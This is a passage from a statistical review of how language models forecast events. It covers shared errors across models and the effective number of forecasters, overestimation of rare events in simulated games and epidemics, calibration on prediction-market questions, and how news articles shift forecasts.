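On the unflagged questions, GPT-4o and Gemini scored barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. This comparison understates the models' accuracy, because the filter removes only questions that all three got right. The scores also don't quite match the description of the filter. Each flagged question can add at most 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total of squared errors, so removing 154 of them should have raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.250 and Claude's to about 0.220. Missing forecasts might explain the discrepancy.

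### A small lean inside large errors

All three models' forecasts were too high on average, by 7 to 14 points. The Brier scores imply that each model's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the standard error over 568 questions is about 0.017. Even Claude's average error is more than four standard errors from zero. Some of the questions must overlap, but chance would be a reasonable explanation for Claude's error only if the 568 questions were equivalent to about 120 independent ones or fewer. For the other two models, the number would have to be even lower.

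The cause is less clear. If about 30% of the questions resolved yes, as on Metaculus generally, hedging alone could produce all of these figures. The calibration results count against one kind of hedging, which is moving sound probabilities toward 50%. If a forecaster did only that, events it put at 50% would still happen about half the time, but events the models put at around 50% usually happened less often. A forecaster who says 50% whenever it has no idea would produce the observed pattern. Claude, at least, did not do this by choosing numbers just above the middle, since it gave only three questions a probability between 50% and 60%.

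People's forecasts were too high as well. Spiro breaks down the errors by topic for about 250 questions. Weighted by the number of questions in each topic, the average error was about +0.05 for the Metaculus community and +0.12 for the models. People who could read the news overestimated by nearly half as much as the models did. People and models may share a tendency to overestimate, or fewer of these events may have happened than anyone had reason to expect.

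The lean is also a small part of the models' error. The square of the average signed error is 3% of Claude's Brier score, 8% of GPT-4o's and 11% of Gemini's. Removing Gemini's lean would lower its score from 0.182 to about 0.162, still nearly twice the community's. The rest of the error varies from question to question, and averaging the three models would remove much of it if they went wrong on different questions.

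### The effective number of forecasters

The three models mostly went wrong on the same questions, and Spiro concludes that they function as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out the flagged questions raised the mean to 0.78.

A short derivation converts a correlation into an effective number of forecasters. Suppose that *k* forecasters have errors with the same variance, σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

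variance of the average = [*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] / *k*² = σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*.

The average of *n* independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for survey samples in the 1960s. With three models and a correlation of 0.77, the effective number is 3/2.54, or 1.18. Spiro's paper gives about 1.3, alongside a formula in which the variance factor is 1/[*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ]. That formula cannot be right, because it makes the average more accurate as the correlation rises. The correct formula approaches 1.3 as the number of models grows without limit, since *n* then tends to 1/ρ. Adding a hundred models with the same correlation would raise the effective number only from 1.18 to about 1.3.

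Averaging the three models' forecasts would still help a little. The published scores and correlations imply a Brier score of about 0.150 for the average, compared with 0.161 for Claude alone and 0.084 for the community.

The formula describes only the part of the error that varies between questions. The three models' average lean of +0.11 would remain in full. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same algebra to panels of evaluators. In its example, a panel of twelve members whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as 1.1 independent members would, while its random noise falls to 0.29 of one member's.

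### How much the outcomes explain

Shared outcomes alone can produce a high correlation between errors, even a perfect one. If one forecaster says 0.3 on every question and another always says 0.6, their errors are −0.7 and −0.4 when an event happens, and +0.3 and +0.6 when it doesn't. The second error is always 0.3 higher than the first, so their correlation is 1, even though neither forecast depends on the question.

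To separate the models' mistakes from the luck of the outcome, let *q* be the best probability that anyone could give with the information available. The error of a forecast *f* for an outcome *y* is then

*f* − *y* = (*f* − *q*) + (*q* − *y*).

Here *f* − *q* is the forecaster's own mistake, and *q* − *y* is luck, which is the same for every forecaster. If the forecasters have no extra knowledge of the outcome, mistakes and luck are uncorrelated, so the covariance between two models' errors equals the covariance between their mistakes plus the variance of the luck. That variance is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which is also the Brier score of a forecaster who makes no mistakes.

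The Metaculus community's Brier score on these 568 questions was 0.084. Its forecasts were not perfect, so the unavoidable error for a forecaster with the same information was probably no more than that. The models' average Brier score was 0.175. Even if their mistakes had been completely unconnected, their errors could have had a correlation of up to about 0.084/0.175, or 0.48, because they would all have shared the unavoidable error.

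The baseline for the observed 0.77 is that figure, not zero. The average covariance between two models' errors was about 0.125, and luck could account for up to 0.084 of it, or about two thirds. If luck contributed that much, the models' mistakes would have a correlation of about 0.5, and the three models would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters.

This estimate is rough mainly because the community had information that the models lacked. People could follow the news and update their forecasts, while the models saw only a title and a background description, so the models faced more unavoidable error. If the best possible forecast from the title and background alone would have scored 0.125, luck would explain the entire correlation. That score is plausible, since someone who knows only that 30% of questions resolve yes can expect to score 0.21. The estimate could also err the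 other way, because part of the community's 0.084 came from its own mistakes and some models may have remembered outcomes that the community could not yet know. The data are compatible with the models' mistakes being strongly connected or almost unconnected.

Spiro also compares the 0.77 with a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds. This range comes from earlier research on group judgment, not from Metaculus users answering these questions, whose errors would contain the same luck. Two people who each scored 0.12, of which 0.084 was unavoidable error, would have an error correlation of 0.70 even if their mistakes were unconnected. As they improved, the correlation would approach 1. A fair comparison would correlate the errors of individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions.

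Human experts and conventional forecasting models share errors. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that averaging more professional economic forecasters' predictions brings sharply diminishing gains, which it attributes to the spread of their errors and the dependence between them. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the COVID-19 forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control combined from many models. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, but would have improved it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

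### Shared errors on questions with known answers

Factual questions avoid the problem of luck because their answers are fixed. But some questions are harder for everyone, and models can fail on the same hard questions without sharing a misconception. Researchers have tried several ways to separate shared misconceptions from shared difficulty.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and, where they knew them,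 shared designs.

Random choice is too low a baseline, though. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone who half understands the question, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that keeps each model's preference for particular options, such as a tendency to choose D. Even against this baseline, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models seemed to share confident errors on 46 science questions. On one question, for example, every model answered D when the key was B. But the sample was too small to be conclusive.

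Kim and colleagues' method also cannot work for binary questions, because any two wrong answers are the same. This makes yes-or-no forecasting an unfavourable case for relying on consensus. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that agreement between models from different companies was a good guide to the right answer on competition mathematics, where wrong answers scatter over many possible values. On one set of 30 problems, choosing the answer with the most support from other models was right 57% of the time, compared with 37% for the most common answer among repeated attempts by one model. Models were never unanimously wrong on the hardest mathematics sets, but they were on 3% of a set of graduate science questions and 14% of a broad multiple-choice test. In Liu's model of the process, shared difficulty makes several models fail together, and a separate factor determines whether they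 converge on one wrong answer, as they must on a binary question.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes a more direct approach by measuring difficulty independently. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their disagreement served as the measure of difficulty. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes any correlation except what difficulty creates, the average fell to 0.06.

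If the nine models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Shared difficulty explained between 7% and 13.5% of that gap, depending on how finely Kohli divided the items. The measure of difficulty may miss things that are hard for language models and easy for people. The models' shared errors leaned toward finding contradictions. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the errors were labeling something a contradiction when it wasn't, although contradiction was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all items.

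The closest parallel to signed forecasting errors comes from numerical estimation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high had an error of +1. Because each model answered each question about 350 times, they could separate its typical error on a question from the random variation between answers. The typical error accounted for about 91% of the variance, so averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7%.

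Different models also had similar typical errors on the same questions. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which resembles hedging toward a middle value of about a million. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the models' errors still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Every model's average error was positive, although for five of them this could have been chance. A consensus of all 15 therefore kept the full average bias. When copies of the same model discussed their answers for several rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the shared error did not change. The researchers estimate that about 5% of the answer key may be wrong, which is too little to explain the correlation.

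The table lists these results alongside Spiro's. It also includes *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 combinations of models and prompts on checking labels for online products.

| Study | Task | Judges or forecasters | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Future events | 3 | 0.77, including luck | 1.2 |
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
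| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough numerical estimates | 30 (hypothetical) | 0.59 | 1.7 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* the panel was more accurate than any single judge. In Kohli's tests the panel at best matched the best model, and on three of the four tasks it was clearly worse. In practice, though, users may not know in advance which model is best.

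Agreement among models also misleads people who have no answers to check against. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes three models that classified students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the models agreed with one another at about 0.77 but with the human consensus at 0.52 to 0.60. Their majority verdict agreed with the human consensus at 0.57, below the best single model.

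### What different companies' models have in common

Spiro suggests three reasons why models from different companies might make the same forecasting errors. The models learn from much of the same internet text, their developers train them on similar human feedback, and nearly all the models use the same basic design, the transformer. The study did not test any of these explanations.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from multiple-choice tests. Its measure of similarity is zero when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty made little difference. The rise was steeper among models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

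Goel and colleagues also compared a Falcon model that is not a transformer with a transformer from the same developer and with transformers from Meta and Mistral. In every pairing, the instruction-tuned models were more similar than the base models. For example, the similarity score for the Falcon transformer and Meta's Llama was 0.04 for the base models and 0.17 for the tuned ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base-model results support this, because the two Falcon models resembled each other more than either resembled the Meta and Mistral models. However, the most similar tuned pairs were transformers from different developers, so a shared architecture may still matter.

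Using models from different companies may therefore not prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most similar at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models failed on the same items.

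Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. In one of their tests, which read verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

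A lean toward yes can make shared errors unavoidable. If two models each accept 60% of a set of false claims, they must both accept at least 20% of the set, even if their reasons differ. Gorbett and colleagues found that in just over half of the pairs they tested, the models' written answers leaned toward yes so strongly that the two models had to share some errors.

### Human forecasters before and after ChatGPT

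If the models learned their errors from human writing, people should have made similar errors before chatbots existed. Spiro tested this by comparing the models' average signed errors on five topics with those of the Metaculus community, separately for questions that resolved before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

| Topic | Community before (points) | Models (points) | Community after (points) | Number of questions |
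|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25.0 | +24.9 | −8.1 | 16 before, 8 after |
| Society | +13.3 | +16.7 | +2.7 | 31 before, 15 after |
| Health | −1.6 | +12.1 | +16.8 | 34 before, 6 after |
| Economics | +0.1 | +7.9 | +1.7 | 20 before, 11 after |
| Geopolitics | +6.8 | +7.4 | −6.5 | 90 before, 19 after |

The models' pattern resembled the community's earlier errors (correlation 0.87, *p* = 0.053) but not its later ones (−0.28). Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The hypothesis is reasonable, but five topics are very little evidence for it. Without technology, which had 16 questions in the earlier period, the first correlation falls to 0.55.

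Shared outcomes are a problem here too. If unusually few of the technology events happened, people and models would both have large positive errors in that topic, even if neither had learned from the other. Both published correlations also use the same set of model errors. If that set covers all the questions, about three quarters of it comes from the earlier period, so it would match the community's earlier errors better even if nobody's habits had changed. The difference between the two periods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.92).

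Models could also have influenced people's forecasts. To test this, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and compared the community's forecast just before November 2022 with its first forecast after the end of January 2023. Forecasts tended to move toward the models' later forecasts (*r* = 0.20). But they also moved toward the truth, as forecasts do when news arrives, and the models' forecasts lay partly in that direction. After allowing for the outcome, Spiro found no statistically significant movement toward the models' forecasts (*p* = 0.36). When a model's forecast was 40 points above the community's, the community moved up by an estimated one extra point or so, with a 95% interval from about one point down to three points up.

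That result does not rule out an influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,300 questions, not the 500 or so that Spiro suggests, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. In early 2023, Metaculus users also could not have consulted GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. An effect would be hard to find among these users anyway, because their forecasts were already far more accurate than the models', and the community median barely moves if only a few of them copy a chatbot.

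## Rare events in simulated worlds with known probabilities

Real questions provide little evidence about rare events. If 100 independent events each have a 1.5% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is about one in five. Showing that forecasts of 3% for such events were too high would take hundreds of resolved questions. Simulated worlds avoid this problem because replaying them shows how likely each event was.

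### Two games and an epidemic

In November 2026 Lee and colleagues published forecasts by 24 models in three simulated worlds. The first is Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 city-building game SimCity. The researchers ran 15 of its ready-made cities with no player and paused each one after 20 and 30 game years. Each model was given a report on the city's population, traffic, pollution, crime and past disasters, and gave probabilities for 25 events, such as a tornado, a fall in population or a nuclear meltdown, at four horizons from three to ten game years ahead. This made 3,000 questions per model, each with a true probability, *q*, measured from 1,000 replays.

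The second world is FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and asked the language models about events up to turn 210. The third is Starsim, a disease simulator. The language models estimated how many of 5,000 simulated people would catch an infection, with and without a vaccination campaign.

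The replays start from the complete saved state of the world, but a model sees only a report, so some error is unavoidable. In the epidemic, though, the report contained nearly everything a forecaster needed. When the researchers put its numbers into textbook epidemic equations, the results were within 2–12% of the true median on every question without vaccination. Only seven of the 24 models scored better than those equations.

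### Too much probability on rare disasters

Of the 3,000 questions about cities, 940 had a true probability above zero but no higher than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. Every model overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%. More capable models tended to overestimate less. The rank correlation between a model's average forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was −0.68.

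The Brier score barely registers mistakes of this kind, so Lee and colleagues used a logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives an event probability *f* has a loss of −log₂ *f* if it happens and −log₂(1 − *f*) if it does not. The average loss is lowest when *f* equals the true probability *q*, and any other forecast adds

KL(*q*‖*f*) = *q* log₂(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) log₂[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*)].

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits. For an event with *q* = 0.015, a forecast of 0.15 costs

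0.015 × log₂(0.1) + 0.985 × log₂(0.985/0.85) = −0.050 + 0.209 ≈ 0.16 bits.

The penalty for a forecast of 0.05 is about 0.025 bits, less than a sixth as much. The score also penalises excessive confidence that the event will not happen. The penalty for a forecast of 0.001 is about 0.039 bits, larger than for 0.05, although 0.001 is closer to the true probability in percentage points.

A forecaster who said 5% on every rare question would have lost 0.035 bits on average, and no model did that well. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, lost 0.048 bits, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash, lost 0.60. The comparison is unfair to the models because they saw the rare events mixed in with all the others, while the constant forecaster would have to know that no event in the set had a probability above 5%.

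### The effect of choosing questions by their true probability

Any forecaster with imperfect knowledge tends to overestimate the probability of events that researchers have selected for being unlikely. Suppose half of all events have a true probability of 10% and the other half 90%. A forecaster always answers 10% or 90%, but chooses the wrong one a third of the time for each kind of event. Its average forecast is ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 90%, or about 37%, for the unlikely events and about 63% for the likely ones. The forecaster seems to overrate unlikely events, but it has no preference for yes, and its average signed error across all events is zero.

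Lee and colleagues' results include a forecaster of this kind. For each question about a city, they calculated a base rate, the average true probability of the same event at the same horizon in the other 14 cities. Over all 3,000 questions, these base rates are right on average by construction. On the rare events, the base rates lost 0.124 bits, and 16 of the 24 models did better. The base rates use information about other cities that the models lacked, but no information about the city in question. A forecaster can therefore have no lean and still do worse on rare events than most of the models did.

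Selection cannot explain the whole overshoot, however, because the overshoot changed with the number of questions in a prompt even when the events stayed the same. In a separate experiment, eight models answered the same questions about five cities, with one to 100 questions per prompt. Their forecasts of rare events were too high by an average of 15.1 points with one question per prompt, 9.6 points with four, and 7.2 points with 50, the number used in the main test. Putting more questions in a prompt did not make the models much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, since the correlation between their forecasts and the true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65. About half of the overshoot on single questions therefore came from asking them one at a time.

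Models may have done worse on rare questions asked singly than in pairs partly because some copied an example from the instructions. The instructions showed the answer format with two sample probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03, and GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the questions it received singly. Leaving out every answer of 0.65 lowered the average loss on single rare questions from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, still well above the 0.139 bits for questions asked in pairs. A longer list may also help a model rate a meltdown as less likely than a tornado, but the experiment did not test this.

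Ignorance of the game does not seem to be the main cause either. The researchers tested each model on 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis works. Models that scored higher made better forecasts on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, even after controlling for general capability (partial correlation 0.59). On rare events the correlation was close to zero (0.12), although this is weak evidence because only 24 models were tested.

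The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The researchers raised the setting for seven models on 200 questions, and five improved slightly. But those questions came from the strategy game, and none was about a rare event. Nobody has shown whether more reasoning would reduce the overshoot.

### Forecasts that were too low in the strategy game

In the strategy game, the models overestimated rare events by even more. On 300 questions with an average true probability of 2%, their average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. But on 750 questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%, all 24 models' forecasts were too low on average, by 7 to 33 percentage points. The models also gave low probabilities to events that were nearly certain.

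| Questions in the strategy game | Average true probability | Models' average forecast | Average base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events | 2% | 21% | 17% |
| Mid-range, least likely tenth of the scale | 9% | 26% | – |
| Mid-range, all | 50% | 31% | 48% |
| Mid-range, most likely tenth of the scale | 91% | 38% | – |

A bias toward yes would raise forecasts for likely and unlikely events alike, so it cannot explain these results. The closest thing to a direct test is a set of 53 questions comparing two civilizations, such as whether the Peruvians will have a larger population than the Latvians. A bias toward yes would favour whichever civilization the question presents as larger, but the models' average error on these questions was zero.

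The forecasts rose by only 17 points between events with a 2% chance and events with a 91% chance. A rise that small is enough to make forecasts too high for rare events and too low for likely ones. The base rates, taken from the other seven games, were also too high for the rare events, averaging 17%. A forecaster who gave those base rates, with no lean up or down, would have made 15 of the models' 19 points of error.

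Individual forecasts were not all close together, though. On the mid-range questions, the average squared distance between forecast and true probability was 0.141, which splits into four terms:

0.141 = 0.041 + 0.050 + 0.075 − 0.025.

The first term is the squared average error. The next two are the variance of the forecasts and the variance of the true probabilities, and the last is twice their covariance, which measures how far the two move together. The variance of the forecasts added 0.050 to the error, while the covariance term removed only 0.025. If each model had repeated its own average forecast on every question, the error would have been 0.116 instead of 0.141. Hedging is therefore a poor description of these forecasts, because they had a standard deviation of about 22 points around an average of 31%, and most of that variation was noise.

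The same noise appeared when the models received new information. In 400 cases the researchers revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked the question again. Forecasts moved by 17 points on average, while the true probabilities moved by 7. The models did not systematically overreact, because their forecasts moved more when the true change was larger, with a slope close to 1. Much of the excess movement was unrelated to the size of the true change. When the researchers asked again without revealing anything, forecasts moved by less than 3 points.

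Noise explains why the models overrated rare events and underrated likely ones, but not why their forecasts averaged 31% when the true probabilities averaged 50%. Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose questions spread evenly over the probability scale. But reweighting the questions to resemble the pool they came from lowers the true average only to 46%, and the base rates still averaged 48%.

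The remaining error is a tendency to expect too little to happen. Forecasts were 21 to 26 points too low on questions about events and thresholds, such as whether a civilization would capture two cities or reach a certain size. At turn 60, few cities had changed hands and the civilizations were still small. Most of them then grew quickly. There was little sign of this growth in the reports, but it would have been clear from any of the other games.

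How high a model's forecasts were in general also affected its scores more than its knowledge did. In this game, a good score on rare events mostly reflects a habit of giving low forecasts. Models that gave higher forecasts on rare events also gave higher forecasts on everything else (rank correlation 0.94). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of the 24 models on rare events and the third worst on mid-range questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was first on mid-range questions and eighteenth on rare events. Asking many questions in one prompt lowered forecasts on all types of question, which improved scores on rare events and worsened them on the rest.

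Averaging the models would not have fixed either error, because all 24 made both.

### Upper estimates that were too low, and a check on measles

Lee and colleagues also asked the models to forecast quantities, such as the number of cities a civilization would capture, as percentiles. A model that gives a 75th percentile assigns a 75% chance to the outcome being at or below that number, so outcomes should exceed it at most 25% of the time. In the strategy game, outcomes exceeded it 55.8% of the time at the longest horizon, 150 turns ahead, and 69.1% of the time at 60 turns. A lean toward answering yes cannot affect these forecasts, because the questions don't have yes-or-no answers.

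The models underestimated eight of the nine kinds of quantity at the longest horizon. The exception was the number of wonders (special buildings), which exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile only 8.2% of the time. A simple forecast based on how the other games had developed had less than a fifth of the best model's excess error. This supports the view that the models did not know how quickly quantities grow in such games.

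A test of whether the error occurs outside games used records of measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962. It gave 28 models the weekly counts from part of a season and asked for percentiles of later counts, in most cases without revealing what the numbers were. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 60.4% of the time two weeks ahead and 82.3% of the time 20 weeks ahead. All 28 models set their estimates too low. On a smaller matched set, telling the models that the numbers were measles cases raised the share of outcomes above the 75th percentile from 85.5% to 91.8%.

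The measles dataset shows the same error as the other dataset, but selection may have produced much of it. The researchers chose seasons with large outbreaks and used the complete record of each season to pick a forecast date before the peak. Cases were therefore certain to rise after that date, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. This selection favours outcomes above the forecast, just as selecting rare events favours outcomes below it. A fair test would compare the models with a simple statistical forecast on the same series. The researchers also found the error only after checking several percentiles, and after their first hypothesis, that the models' lower estimates were too high, had failed.

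### Overrating rare events and being too sure

A model can overestimate the probability of rare events even though the events it calls unlikely happen more often than it forecasts. Consider a forecaster that confuses 10% events with 90% events a third of the time. Its average forecast for events with a 10% chance is 37%. But a third of the events to which it gives 10% have a 90% chance, so 37% of the events in that group happen. The same forecaster therefore looks too cautious when events are sorted by true probability and too confident when they are sorted by forecast.

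The strategy game shows this pattern. On the mid-range questions, the models gave 3,189 forecasts below 10%. Those forecasts averaged 5%, but the events' true probabilities averaged 44%. The 261 forecasts of 90% or more averaged 92%, but the true probabilities averaged 70%. The gap at the low end is partly artificial, because the set contained no events with true probabilities below 5%. People who use a model never see the true probabilities, so they can sort events only by forecast. Their practical risk is that events with low forecasts happen more often than the model predicts.

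Studies of real prediction markets also group results by forecast, and they mostly report overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on events. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, and 40% resolved yes. When a model was more than 90% sure of its answer, it was wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

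Many of the study's other figures are unreliable because four of the five models seem to have misunderstood the question. Each model answered yes or no and then gave its confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". A model that answers no should usually give a number below 50, but most of the models didn't.

| Model | Yes answers | Confidence of 50 or more | Wrong when over 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
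| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 32% |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 28% |

GPT-5.2 answered no to 231 questions but gave a number below 50 only once. It was almost certainly reporting its confidence in whichever answer it gave. Nel treated the numbers as probabilities of yes, so a confident, correct no counted as a large error. This probably explains GPT-5.2's Brier score of 0.433, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. It also undermines Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, which rests largely on that model. The error rates in the last column are more reliable because they compare the yes-or-no answer with the outcome.

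Claude Opus 4.5 is the only one of the five whose numbers mostly match its answers, so only its forecasts can be checked for a directional error. They averaged about 44%, with an average signed error of +4 points. The standard error is nearly 3 points, so this could be chance. Claude was too sure at the extremes. Of the 36 events it put below 10%, with an average forecast of 5%, seven happened (19%). Of the 20 events it put above 90%, 14 happened. The samples are small, but in them Claude underrated the events it considered least likely. This is compatible with the overestimates in Micropolis, because Lee and colleagues sorted events by true probability rather than by forecast.

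A larger study found that lack of knowledge matters more than poor calibration. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, with no news or background. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.216. For Claude Opus, they split the score into three parts:

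Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each bin and the share of those events that happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Perfect recalibration would remove only the reliability term, improving Opus's score from 0.193 to 0.181. Perfect resolution would be 0.215, and Opus achieved 0.034. The square of the average signed error cannot exceed the reliability term, so Opus's forecasts were at most about 11 points too high or too low on average.

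Li and colleagues also found that the models' squared errors correlated at 0.62 on these later questions, up from 0.42 on questions that resolved before 2025. They attribute the increase to shared hedging, which may be right. But models that are sensibly cautious without news would also have highly correlated errors, because they are forecasting the same outcomes. Squared errors also cannot show whether the models' forecasts were biased in the same direction.

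Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, report better calibration. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, covers 1,367 resolved events and more than 72,000 yes-or-no markets on them, and they describe many models' calibration errors as small. The models had much more help than in the other two studies. Before each forecast they received recent news and current market prices, which are forecasts by people with money at stake. A model that repeats the price will be about as well calibrated as the market. Many of the markets are also easy to calibrate on. For example, only one of 30 teams can win a basketball championship, so a low probability for most of them will be about right. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge a rare event that has no market.

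## Forecasts with and without news articles

Language models have no information about events after their training ends, so most forecasting systems give them recent news before they make a forecast. The news should make forecasts more accurate, but journalists write more about things that might happen than about things that probably won't. A model that doesn't correct for this could overestimate how likely events are.

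In 2024, Halawi and colleagues described the usual pipeline for forecasting with news articles. A language model writes several search queries, and a search engine returns articles from before the forecast date. The model rates each article's relevance, and the system drops the low-rated ones. The model then summarises the rest, writes out reasons for yes and for no, and gives a probability. The system repeats the forecasting step several times and takes the median.

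Giving a model news articles does not always help much. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that a fixed round of searches with the weaker of two search services improved the Brier score on ForecastBench questions only from 0.123 to 0.122. The score was 0.114 when the model could choose its own follow-up searches on the better service. Neither comparison shows whether the news raised or lowered the forecasts.

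### Higher forecasts and worse scores

Lu and Zhang (2026) published average forecasts as well as scores in *The Corroboration Illusion*. They ran the usual pipeline on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions from Polymarket and similar platforms, choosing subjects where news could plausibly be relevant. Only 15% of the questions resolved yes. The forecasters were two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes 3 (a version of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B). The articles came from a public archive of 17.4 million news pages. To prevent leakage, the search covered only pages archived in the 60 days before the forecast date. Each model read summaries of up to ten articles, and its forecast was the median of five attempts.

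| Forecaster | Average forecast | Average signed error | Brier score | Ranking (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | +0.18 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, news | 0.49 | +0.34 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | +0.27 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, news | 0.48 | +0.33 | 0.226 | 0.750 |
| Always 15% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.500 |

Both models overestimated the probability of events even without news articles, and adding the articles made this worse. A constant forecast of 15% would have beaten all of these forecasts, but choosing that number would have required knowing the base rate in advance. Market prices on the forecast date scored 0.074.

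The last column measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking can improve while the Brier score gets worse, because ranking depends only on the order of the forecasts.

Suppose that one of five events happens. Without news, a model gives that event a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. It ranks the event above three of the four others, and its Brier score is 0.142. With news, it gives the event 0.70 and the others 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. It now ranks the event above all four others, but its Brier score worsens to 0.204 because its forecasts for the events that didn't happen are much too high.

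The real improvement in ranking was small and may be chance. About 75 of the 500 questions resolved yes, which gives each figure in the last column a standard error of about 0.035. (In their text, Lu and Zhang describe an improvement from 0.71 to 0.74, but the second figure comes from a run with a different prompt.)

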